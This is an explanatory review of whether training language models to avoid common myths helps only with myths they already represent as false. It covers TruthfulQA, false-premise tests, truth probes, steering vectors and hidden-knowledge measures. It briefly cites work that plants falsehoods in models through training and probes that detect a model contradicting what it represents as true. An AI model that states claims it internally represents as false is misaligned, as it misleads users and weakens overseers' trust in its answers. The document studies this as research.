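# Whether teaching a language model to stop repeating myths works only for myths it already represents as false

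## The rule "do not repeat common myths" and what a model must know to follow it

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next word is, given the preceding text. Developers first train it on a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, and then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Web text contains many myths, or false claims that many people repeat, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis or that humans use only a tenth of their brains. A model that continues such text well will sometimes assert these myths.

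Developers can reduce this with few examples. Training on a few dozen to a few thousand questions with truthful answers can make a model more truthful about topics that none of the examples covered. We call this rule extrapolation, meaning that the lesson spreads from some examples to cases that share no facts with them. An example about knuckles contains no information about what the distress call SOS stood for. If a model trained on the knuckles example now gets SOS right, it must have learned the fact about SOS somewhere else, presumably in its original training. This motivates the claim under examination, that the lesson spreads only to myths the model already represents internally as false.

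### Why predicting text produces myths

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, distinguished two causes of false answers. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123 (it is 152,643) because it had not learned multiplication well enough. A model that predicted text better would make this mistake less often. GPT-3 also answered that coughing can help stop a heart attack. Better prediction may not correct this answer, because people do write that sentence. Lin and colleagues call such an answer an imitative falsehood, meaning a false statement that the training text makes likely. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, call the same cause "garbage in, garbage out" and note that the training after text prediction does reduce common misconceptions.

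Three researchers wrote the 817 questions in the TruthfulQA benchmark to draw out imitative falsehoods. The questions span 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. The researchers tested their first batch on GPT-3 and discarded the questions it consistently answered correctly, leaving 437. They then wrote 380 more without that filter. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" passes. A separate score measures whether the answer is informative.

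The best model in the original study was truthful on 58% of the questions, and the human participant on 94%. Larger models generally did worse. With the standard prompt, truthfulness fell from 37% for the smallest GPT-3 to 20% for the largest. To check whether odd phrasing was to blame, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these control questions.

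The 58% came from the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. That prompt raised the share of truthful answers from 20% to 58%, but the share that were both true and informative rose only from 18% to 21%, compared with 87% for the human participant. Most of the gain therefore came from noncommittal answers. A model can follow an instruction not to repeat myths without stating many more facts.

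These results are out of date. Models released within months of the benchmark already scored higher, and among the largest of them truthfulness rose with size again. Parts of the answer key are also out of date. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) reports updates to 238 entries with missing or outdated answers, and *DISCO* (2025) uses the original team's revised edition, which has 791 questions. Some answers scored as false on an uncorrected copy therefore reflect errors in the key.

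### How recent models do on myths

Recent models mostly do better than people when asked directly whether a myth is true. In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, Koopman and Zuccon (2025) asked four models whether 50 popular claims about psychology were true or false. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 endorsed 8% of them, Llama 3.3 endorsed 22% and GPT-4o endorsed 24%, compared with 51% to 63% in human samples. Some items are arguable (the answer key lists the claim that psychiatric labels stigmatize people as a myth), so some of the models' endorsements may reflect disagreement with the key.

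These figures depend considerably on how the question is worded. Endorsement generally rose when users said they believed the claim. Koopman and Zuccon also had a model write a passage explaining why each claim is a myth, then included it with the question. Endorsement dropped to zero for three models and to 8% for GPT-4o. They conclude that the models already had the knowledge to refute the myths. That is plausible, but a fluent refutation written on request is weak evidence of what a model represents as true. The request had already said the claim was a myth, and passages written on request in favour of the myths raised Llama 3.3's endorsement rate to 65%.

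Myths are harder to catch when a user takes them for granted. *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths* (Richter, Spitzer and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek on 20 false beliefs about the brain and learning. The models misjudged 26% to 27% of statements presented on their own, compared with the 40% to 60% that teachers typically misjudge. When a question assumed the myth, as when a teacher asks for materials for "visual learners", the models failed to flag it 51% to 66% of the time. Asking them to rely on scientific evidence helped only a little, but asking them to correct unsupported assumptions reduced the failures to between 14% and 24%. The models could therefore correct many of these myths, but often didn't unless the prompt asked them to.

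Newer models show the same gap, and in some cases a wider one. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 300 false premises, presenting each premise first by itself and then within a routine writing task. The models corrected 80% to 99% of the premises presented by themselves. Within the task, GPT-5.1 fell from 96% to 10% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 99% to 68%. Qwen3.5-Plus had the smallest drop, from 99% to 80%. The tasks included an instruction that discouraged unsolicited comments, and the researchers prepared up to ten wordings per premise, so the in-task rates are probably closer to a worst case than to everyday use. Also, not all 300 premises are myths in the sense of claims that many people repeat.

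*When Machines Get It Wrong* (Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel, 2026) points the other way. It reports an error rate of 44.8% for GPT-4, Claude and Gemini on statements about autism, against 36.2% for 178 Spanish participants. But the scoring is hard to follow. In the paper's item-by-item results, people wrongly agreed with about 22% of the myths and failed to agree with about 28% of the facts, and no average of those two numbers gives 36.2%. The finding is weak evidence until someone repeats it with clearer scoring.

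### Looking inside a model, and changing what it says

A model's answers alone do not settle which claims it represents as false, so researchers also examine its activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. They train a probe, a simple and usually linear classifier, to predict a property such as truth from those numbers. If a probe trained on true and false sentences about geography also classifies "coughing stops heart attacks" as false, that is some evidence that the model represents the claim as false.

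There are three common ways to teach the rule. Few-shot prompting puts several example questions and answers in the prompt, without changing the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Fine-tuning changes the weights by training a finished model further on a comparatively small set of examples. Steering adds a vector to the model's activations while it generates its answer, also without changing the weights.

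Chen and colleagues steered a model toward correcting false premises. They took pairs of prompts containing the same false premise, one that led to a correction and one that led to compliance, and averaged the difference between the activations at the last word of each prompt. They scaled this average to length one to get a direction d. During generation, they replaced the activation h at one middle layer with h + αd, where α sets the strength. This raised the correction rate of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, from 0% to 58%. The vector d is the same for every question and contains no information specific to any one premise, so any correct facts in the new answers were already available to the model.

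### Four states a model can be in

A model may already state the truth when asked about a given myth. There is then nothing left to teach it about that myth, although clumsy training can still do damage.

A myth is *known but misstated* when the model represents it as false but still states it. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) gives a small example. After training on planted falsehoods, a Llama model asserted the false answer to a question about a city 17 times, and in 10 of those cases it scored the true answer as more probable. The same happened five times with a Gemma model and once with a Qwen model. No model gave the true answer while scoring the false one as more probable. These falsehoods were newly planted, though, whereas a common myth has been in the training text from the start.

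Chen and colleagues make a similar case using activations from Qwen3.5-9B. As the model processed the false premise, its activations were nearly identical whether or not it later corrected the error, and its measured surprise at those words was closely correlated across the two conditions (r = 0.96). This shows that the task wording did not change how the model processed the premise. It does not quite show that the model represented the premise as false, since an unusual true sentence can also be surprising. Better evidence of knowledge is that the model corrected the same premise when it was presented alone.

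With an *unknown fact*, the model has no usable information about whether the myth is true. It may still repeat the myth because the myth appeared often enough in its training data to be the most likely continuation, or it may guess. Kalai and colleagues explain that guessing is so common because most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model tuned to score well on them should always guess. The truthful response here is to abstain, by saying "I don't know" or refusing to answer.

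The last kind is the *believed myth*, which the model represents as true internally and also treats as true in its behaviour. The model gives the same false answer for a myth it represents as false but still repeats, so telling the two apart requires further evidence, either from activations or from asking in other ways.

A coarser version of this sorting appears in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024), which divides false answers into those where the model lacks the correct answer and those where it has the answer and errs anyway. The paper found the second kind to be common across models and datasets. It also found that different models fail on different questions, so a list of the myths one model repeats despite having the correct answer will not work for another model.

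A model can represent a myth as false without knowing the right answer. Representing the myth as false is enough to answer "Can coughing effectively stop a heart attack?", since the answer is "no". But for "What did SOS originally stand for?", a model might represent "Save Our Ship" as false without representing the truth, which is that the letters stood for nothing. TruthfulQA would still count its bare denial as truthful. A rise in truthfulness scores can therefore come from correct facts, denials, or abstentions (and, in multiple-choice versions, from skill at reading surface cues in the options).

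### The claim in its weak and strong forms

The claim can be tested on myths that share no facts with the training examples and that the model got wrong before training. Among the myths the model already represented as false, let *k* be the share it rejects after training, and let *n* be the same share among the other myths, with abstentions counted separately. The weak form of the claim is that *k* is larger than *n*, meaning that training generalizes better to myths the model already represented as false. The strong form is that *k* is above zero and *n* is zero, meaning that training generalizes only to those myths. Evidence for the weak form is easily mistaken for evidence for the strong form.

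Suppose we ask a model about 100 myths, and whenever it represents a myth as false, it also represents the right answer. Training then teaches it to always say what it represents as true.

| State before training | Myths (invented) | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the truth | 40 | Correct | Correct |
| Known but misstated | 35 | The myth | Correct |
| Unknown fact | 15 | The myth or another wrong guess | A guess, or abstention |
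| Believed myth | 10 | The myth | The myth |

Correct answers rise from 40 to 75. If the model also learns to abstain where it has no information, another 15 answers become truthful, and it will score 90 on a benchmark that accepts "I don't know". The last 10 answers stay false because the model represents those myths as true and sincerely reports them. If the model had the right answer for only 20 of the 35 misstated myths, and could only say the other 15 were false, it would give 60 full answers and 15 bare denials instead of 75 full answers.

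Suppose an experimenter sees only the totals, 40 correct answers before training and 75 after. Training might have corrected all 35 of the myths that the model repeated despite representing them as false, and none of the other 25, as the strong form predicts. It might have corrected 30 of the 35 and 5 of the 25, which fits the weak form and refutes the strong one. Or it might have corrected 20 of the 35 and 15 of the 25, roughly the same rate in both groups, which would mean prior knowledge made no difference. A model that had learned to deny whatever sounds like folklore could produce that last pattern even if it had no information about the particular myths. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to sort the questions by what the model represented before training, and most experiments on truthfulness training skip that step.

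## How to measure whether a model holds the correct fact

An experimenter who wants to sort myths by what a model represented before training cannot rely on the model's answer alone. Researchers have four main alternatives: asking the question many times, asking the model to judge a statement, comparing how it scores right and wrong answers, and reading its activations with a probe. These methods often give different results for the same fact. Researchers have tried them mostly on trivia, where a wrong answer is often a guess. Some of them work poorly on myths, which are common in the training text.

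### Asking the question many times

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives each possible next token a probability, and a separate rule uses those probabilities to pick one. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, so the same question always gets the same answer. Sampling picks at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. A researcher can sample many answers to the same question and count how often the correct one comes up.

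Simhi and colleagues used such counts to separate the errors a model makes despite knowing the answer from those it makes because it doesn't know. For each trivia question, they took one greedy answer and five samples at a fairly low temperature, and checked whether the correct answer appeared in the first five tokens of each. They counted the model as knowing the answer if it appeared all six times and as ignorant if it never appeared, and dropped the remaining questions.

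They then asked the known questions again with altered prompts. The mildest change was an added instruction to be factual and precise, and the harshest was to put three other questions with wrong answers at the start. Three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters now answered between 4% and 24% of the known questions wrongly, and these wrong answers are the errors despite knowledge.

A further instruction to be factual, whatever problems the text might contain, corrected 9% to 51% of the errors despite knowledge but only about 1% to 3% of the errors of ignorance. This closely resembles the claim about myths, with a prompt in place of training. However, much of the contrast comes from how the groups were formed. The model had already answered every question in the first group correctly in all six attempts, so the instruction only had to undo the effect of the altered prompt. In the second group,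 it had to elicit a correct answer that the model had not given in six attempts. Oddly, telling a model to be factual also caused some of these errors, while correcting others. Many of the answers probably flip with any small change in wording.

Six samples can identify a fact that a model usually gets right and occasionally misstates, but not a myth that it represents as false and still reliably repeats. For example, a model might represent "Save Our Ship" as a false account of SOS but give that account every time. It would score zero out of six, and the experimenter would attribute the error to ignorance.

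*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) has the same limit. It uses "default belief" to mean a stance that a model's ordinary assistant persona takes consistently when it has no incentive to lie. Von Klinski and colleagues sampled five answers per question under a plain assistant prompt and discarded the questions where the answer was factually wrong. This suited their aim of testing whether probes detect when a model playing a flat-earther contradicts what it otherwise gets right. But discarding those questions also excluded any myth the assistant repeats by default, so the results provide no evidence about myths the model believes or myths it repeats while representing them as false.

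### Making recall easier

One way to address the blind spot is to look for the right answer among a model's less likely answers. According to *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), a wrong greedy answer may only mean that the right one has a low probability. The paper used reinforcement learning to reward models for their own rare correct answers. This made the models recall facts reliably without teaching them new ones, provided that they already produced the correct answer occasionally.

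Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, changed the context instead. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the article text leading up to the fact, typically about 100 words. The model then had to complete the sentence or answer a question about it, with eight attempts at each task. They count a fact as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers are correct on at least one of the two tasks. They count it as known if the model meets the same threshold on each of four ordinary questions asked without the article text. Two of the four are reversed, for example asking which band played its first gig at a given club rather than where a given band played its first gig.

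GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% of them when they had to answer immediately. Letting models reason before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. So when a large model gets a fact from Wikipedia wrong, it has usually encoded the fact but failed to recall it.

When a model completes encyclopedia articles correctly for nearly all myths, this shows that the correct statements are available to it in some context, but not that it treats nearly all the myths as false. An encyclopedia article makes the encyclopedia's version the likely continuation. The same model might complete a forum post with the myth, since its training text contained both.

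Researchers can also give the model the start of the correct answer and see whether it can finish it. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models the first token. On English trivia questions whose answers were at least two tokens long, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. However, the hint can give the answer away, since someone who reads "Agatha" can guess "Christie" without knowing who wrote the book.

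Sok and colleagues compared how confidently models continued a correct first token and an incorrect one of the same type and prior probability. The models continued the correct token more confidently, so they had at least some information linking it to the question, but they rarely produced it unaided. The method doesn't work for a question like "Can coughing stop a heart attack?", because the first token, "no", is already the whole answer.

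### Asking the model to judge a statement

A researcher can also show the model a candidate answer and ask whether it is correct. Researchers often use the probability that the model assigns to "True", written P(True), rather than its reply. This method suits myths because the candidate can be the myth itself. It can also detect facts that the model holds but would seldom produce. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, for example, models had more trouble answering reversed questions than direct ones, but no more trouble picking the answer from a list.

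The main danger is that a model may favor one verdict regardless of the statement. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, asked 16 open models to classify true, false and made-up statements, and found that models tend to choose one label too often. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, favored "false". Such a model will reject many myths it has no information about, and an experimenter who tests only myths will mistake this bias for knowledge. Including true statements that sound just as much like folklore would reveal the bias.

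### Ranking correct answers above incorrect ones

A lean toward "true" or "false" matters less if the researcher compares answers to the same question. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge in this way. They collect plausible answers to a question, score each one, and form every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect answer. The model's knowledge of the question is the share of pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score:

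K = (1 / |Ω|) · Σ I[ S(q, a) > S(q, ã) ]

Here q is the question, a is a correct answer and ã is an incorrect one. The sum runs over Ω, the set of all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, and |Ω| is the number of pairs. S is the scoring method. I equals 1 if the correct answer scores strictly higher and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as a failure. K = 1 means perfect knowledge, where every correct answer scores above every incorrect one. K resembles an AUROC (the chance that a detector scores a random positive above a random negative) calculated within a single question.

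The definition allows any scoring function S, so a researcher can compare what a model expresses with what it encodes. Gekhman and colleagues call a score external if it uses only the probabilities the model outputs, such as the probability of producing the answer, or P(True). An internal score can use the model's activations, and theirs is the output of a linear probe. If the internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external one, the model has hidden knowledge.

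One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, made by Volvo Buses, but "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of producing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 (lowest) | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
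| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight correct-incorrect pairs. When answers are scored by the model's probability of producing them, "Volvo" scores higher than every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none, so K is 3/8. With P(True), "Volvo Buses" scores higher than three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", while "Volvo" scores higher than two, so K is 5/8. The probe scores both correct answers above all four wrong ones, so K is 1.

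But every probe score in the table is below 0.5, so the probe would have rejected all six answers, including the correct ones, if used as a true-or-false classifier. K measures only the order of the scores, so a model can rank the truth above a myth without representing the myth as false. For instance, it may score both as fairly likely to be true.

### Knowledge that never reaches the output

Gekhman and colleagues applied the measure to about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, using Llama, Mistral and Gemma models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They drew 1,000 answers per question, had another model mark them, and added the correct answer by hand if it had not come up. For every model and every type of question, the probe gave a higher K than any external score. Internal K was on average 40% higher than external K, with the gap ranging from 14% for Llama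 to 57% for Gemma. At the average gap, an external K of 0.5 would correspond to an internal K of about 0.7.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2% when the test also required the model to give that answer a probability below 1%. Luck may explain some of the cases in which the model had produced only a handful of different wrong answers. These rankings can't be due to a bias toward probable answers, because the correct answers were extremely improbable.

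If an experimenter sorts questions by sampling the model's answers, the "unknown" group will include some facts that the model encodes but never states. If training then gets the model to state them, the strong form of the claim about myths would seem to fail, even though the real error was in the sorting.

Such knowledge is also easier to find than to use. Choosing the probe's top answer from the 1,000 samples raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. When Gekhman and colleagues made sure the correct answer was among the candidates, accuracy reached 32.0%. A method that only selects among answers the model already produces would miss that additional 8.3-point gain.

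### Whether a probe finds extra knowledge

All of this depends on trusting the probe, which *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) gave an earlier reason to question. The paper compared probes with direct questions on two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. The probes were more accurate on all three datasets, but the paper traced much of the advantage to better calibration. A score is well calibrated if, among the answers it rates as 70% likely to be correct, about 70% are. The probes came close to this, while the models' direct answers were often far too confident.

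| Dataset | GPT2-XL, asked directly | GPT2-XL, probe | GPT-J, asked directly | GPT-J, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no search questions) | 61.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 76.1% | 78.8% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 51.1% | 63.5% | 50.4% | 71.0% |

If a model represents a myth as false but repeats it anyway, the probe should give the right answer with high confidence while the model gives the wrong one with high confidence. Such cases were rare on BoolQ and SciQ, where most disagreements involved low confidence from the probe, the model or both. Only CREAK had a substantial number, but the probe also made many errors there, and the model's direct answers were no better than guessing. Liu and colleagues used one prompt per dataset and suspect that a better one would have changed the CREAK results considerably.

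They also found that probing and asking the model directly succeeded on partly different questions, so a weighted average of their scores beat the probe alone in four of six comparisons. After they fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-answer pairs, asking it directly was more accurate than probing the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe stayed ahead by 1.7 points on BoolQ. Some of what looks like hidden knowledge therefore comes from training the probe on examples that the original model didn't get before being asked directly.

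The calibration objection applies less to *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on the order of the scores, and stretching or shrinking all the scores for a question leaves that order unchanged. The point about training examples still applies, because Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on 2,000 questions and compared it with scores from a model that had no such training. Their 40% is good evidence that the activations contain usable information about the right answer, but weaker evidence that the model has knowledge that better questioning could not reach.

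A probe can also learn something that only correlates with truth. If researchers train it on correct answers and invented wrong ones, it may learn which answers the model is likely to give. If they train it on the model's own right and wrong answers, it may learn whether the model is usually right about the subject, rather than which answer is right. Gekhman and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by training mostly on questions the model could answer, pairing its correct answer with a wrong one it had also produced. They did not test how much this helped.

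In one test by Von Klinski and colleagues, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction, giving "(13)" where the user had asked for square brackets, and the wrong answer followed it. A probe they had trained on plain true and false statements almost always scored the wrong answer higher, with an AUROC of 0.07 on Llama 3.3 70B (guessing gives 0.5). With myths, likelihood is probably a bigger worry than instruction-following. A common myth is likely text almost by definition, so a probe that tracks likelihood will score it as true whatever else the model represents.

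### True, false or neither

Most truth probes classify a statement as either true or false, which leaves no category for facts the model doesn't know. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue for adding one. They count a statement as true for a model if the model's internal knowledge supports it strongly enough, false if that knowledge supports its negation strongly enough, and neither otherwise. A model may therefore lack support for "coughing stops heart attacks" without representing it as false.

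Testing this required statements that no model could have learned about, so the study used invented ones, such as one placing the city of Staakess in a country called Marbate. It mixed these with true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Two-way probes often classified the invented statements as true or false with confidence, even when an added rule let them abstain. A probe trained on all three classes (true, false and invented) did much better. Its directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, whereas they would be if a single scale ran from one to the other.

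An experiment with a two-way probe could classify many claims whose truth the model doesn't know as myths it represents as false. If training then failed to correct them, the experimenter would wrongly blame the training. Adding a third verdict for unknown claims is a clear improvement, but using invented names may make the task too easy. A probe can learn to recognise unfamiliar names, which won't help it with the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, where every word is familiar and only the connection is in doubt.

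Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also object to treating human labels as a record of what the model knows. The statement that Bissau is in Congo can be correctly labeled false even if the model has never learned anything about Bissau. This matters for myths the model believes, because a probe trained on correct labels is rewarded for matching the world even where the model's own knowledge differs. Their own probe only partly avoids the problem, because its true and false examples still take their labels from reference databases and include obscure cities and drugs that a small model may not know.

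### A model that corrects a falsehood only when asked

Even when a model passes these tests for a fact, it may not use that fact in other contexts. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, presented Minerva-7B, a small model trained largely on Italian and English text, with falsehoods about 25 facts, each in five ways. When the prompt asserted the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model got between one and four of the 25 wrong, depending on the framing. When the prompt took the falsehood for granted, for example by asking how many people live in "London, capital of France", the model accepted it 18 times.

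A table caption in the paper says that the question was identical in all five versions, but the text says that the presupposing version asked about something else, and the London example supports the text. The comparison therefore mixes changes in how the prompt introduced the falsehood with changes in whether it asked about it. This matters little here. The model had the correct fact in most cases and used it mainly when the question required it, much as the larger models did in Chen and colleagues' tests of false premises. Such a fact will count as known if the model is asked about it directly, but as misstated if the myth is only assumed in a request for something else.

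Davide and Collovà also used a lens, a method that translates activations in the model's middle layers into the words they make more likely. In 25 of the 29 errors, the true answer was among the ten highest-ranked tokens. This count may overstate how often the model held the correct fact, since the words "capital of France" could bring up "Paris" by association even if the model did not represent the London claim as false.

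Davide and Collovà then removed the direction for the false word from the activations while the model answered. This corrected 11 of the 25 cases and made three worse, whereas removing a random direction corrected none. So the false word in the activations was helping to prevent the correct answer. A separate probe could tell true premises from false ones with 77% accuracy, but removing its direction corrected none of the 25. This suggests that a direction that predicts truth may not control the answer, but the test isn't decisive. The probe was most accurate at layer 10, and they removed its direction only at layers 19 to 29, where its accuracy had fallen to about 61%.

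## What truth probes read and how far they carry across topics

If training on the knuckles example corrects a model's answer about SOS, it must have changed something the model uses for both questions. That could be a truth signal, a pattern in the activations that marks statements as true or false regardless of topic. A few examples could teach a model with such a signal to say whatever the signal marks as true. But if the model marks truth differently in medicine and history, training on medical examples can't correct its historical answers this way. It could still correct them in other ways, such as by teaching the model to deny whatever sounds like folklore.

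### Finding a truth direction

To train a truth probe, researchers give the model many short statements known to be true or false. For each statement, they record one layer's activations at the last word or the full stop, when the model has processed the whole statement. Each statement then has a list of numbers x (4,096 of them in Llama 3 8B) and a label y, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. Researchers usually subtract the average x first, so that the probe's scores center on zero. A linear probe computes a statement's score by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results. The list of weights, θ, is a direction in activation space.

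A logistic probe turns the sum into a probability that the statement is true:

p(x) = σ(θ·x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts θ to make this loss as small as possible:

L(θ) = −Σ [ y log p(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(x)) ]

The loss is high when the probe gives a low probability to the correct label. The mean difference needs no such fitting. It is the average activation of the true statements minus that of the false ones:

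θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains why a logistic probe and the mean difference can give different directions. Suppose the statements also vary in formality, and the direction for formality is not at right angles to the direction for truth. A logistic probe tilts away from the truth direction to cancel the interference from formality, which helps it separate true statements from false ones. It may therefore classify well along a direction that the model itself doesn't use. The mean difference stays on the truth direction as long as the true and false statements are equally formal on average. To classify more statements of the same kind with the mean difference, Marks and Tegmark add this tilt by computing σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹x), where θ is the mean difference, x is a statement's activation vector, and Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class.

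### Evidence for a shared direction

Marks and Tegmark studied Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used simple true and false statements about where cities are, what Spanish words mean and which of two numbers is larger, all facts the models had almost certainly learned.

They first plotted the activations along the two directions in which they varied most, without using the true/false labels. In the two larger models, true and false statements formed separate clusters, and the axis that separated statements about cities often, but not always, separated other topics too. In the 13-billion-parameter model, for example, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions, but in the 70-billion-parameter model they separated in the same direction.

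In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified statements about Spanish translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy. The two topics have almost nothing in common except that statements about them can be true or false, so this is good evidence of a shared signal.

Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the probes were only detecting likely text, which is a serious worry for myths. In negated statements, likely text tends to be false. For example, the model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France. Truth and log probability correlated at −0.89 across the negated translations. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets of this kind, while truth probes could do well on them.

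The third kind of evidence comes from changing the activations. Marks and Tegmark took false statements about Spanish words and added a probe's direction to the activations, scaled so that it would turn the average false statement into the average true one in the probe's training data. They then measured how far the model's verdict moved:

E = (D* − D⁻) / (D⁺ − D⁻)

Here D is the probability of answering "TRUE" minus the probability of answering "FALSE". D⁻ is its average for false statements, D⁺ its average for true ones, and D* its average for false statements after the change. If E is 0, the change had no effect. If E is 1, the model answers "TRUE" to false statements as confidently as it does to true ones. A reverse test subtracted the direction from true statements.

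| Source of the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City statements and their negations | Logistic | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| City statements and their negations | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

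A direction learned from statements about cities therefore changed the model's judgments about Spanish words. The mean difference usually had a larger effect than the other kind of probe, although both classified the Spanish statements about equally well. But the likelihood direction also had a considerable effect, and truth and likelihood are hard to distinguish on the affirmative Spanish statements, where truth and log probability correlate at 0.95. The transfer results are therefore stronger evidence than the interventions that the signal isn't just likelihood.

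Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they could not distinguish "true" from "commonly believed", because all their statements were uncontroversial. This limit matters more here because myths are commonly believed but false.

### How the word "not" misleads a probe

Probes trained only on affirmative statements often fail on statements containing "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this failure with two directions. They approximate the activation of a statement as

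a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

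In affirmative statements, truth shifts the activation by τ(t_G + t_P), so a probe trained only on these learns roughly the direction t_G + t_P. True and false negated statements differ by 2(t_G − t_P). Measured along the direction that the probe learned, the gap between them is

2(t_G − t_P)·(t_G + t_P) = 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

If the two directions are equally long, the gap is zero and the probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones. If t_P is longer, the gap is negative and the probe scores the false ones higher.

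Training on both kinds of statement solves most of this. Bürger and colleagues trained on five of six topics and tested on the sixth. Their classifier, which relies on t_G, was 94% accurate on topics it had not seen. An ordinary logistic probe trained on the same balanced data did just as well, so on new topics the data mattered more than the method. They also found topic-specific truth information. After they removed both directions, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but the direction it found didn't work for other topics.

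The balance between the two directions changes across the model's layers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured both directions at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and t_G about 9%. At layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues had studied in a closely related model, each explained about a third, and by layer 16 t_G explained more. Transfer changed as the formula predicts. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities labelled true negated statements false and false ones true, but from the middle layers on they classified negated statements well. A researcher who probes an early layer could therefore conclude that a model represents a myth as true when the probe is mostly responding to the word "not".

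### Why a model might learn to track truth

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that language models develop a truth signal when learning to predict text because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If a text has just called the moon landing a hoax, "the Earth is flat" becomes a more likely continuation. A model can therefore predict the rest of a text better if it tracks whether the text has been true so far.

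Their evidence from real text is thin. In a corpus of news articles, annotators marked about 2% of events as certainly false, and two such events appeared in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. But labels of this type record whether the article presents an event as having happened. If an article correctly reported that a strike did not take place, the strike would be labeled false, so the clustering may not involve false claims at all.

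The more useful part is a very small model in which they could follow the whole mechanism. Each training text has four tokens, x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects and y and y′ are attributes, as in "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that can tell from the first pair which kind of text it is in will predict y′ better. When there are many possible attributes, the average saving is

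H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is one bit per prediction if half the texts are true, and about 0.08 bits if 99% are.

The model has a single attention layer, which adds up learned contributions from the tokens so far. For "capital of France", the layer contributes +Paris and −"capital of France". For "Paris", it contributes −Paris and +"capital of France". When the two appear together, these contributions cancel. If "Rome" appears in place of "Paris", four terms remain: +Paris, −"capital of France", −Rome and +"capital of Italy". If every contribution has strength 1, the squared length of the sum is 0 for the correct pair and 4 for the incorrect one.

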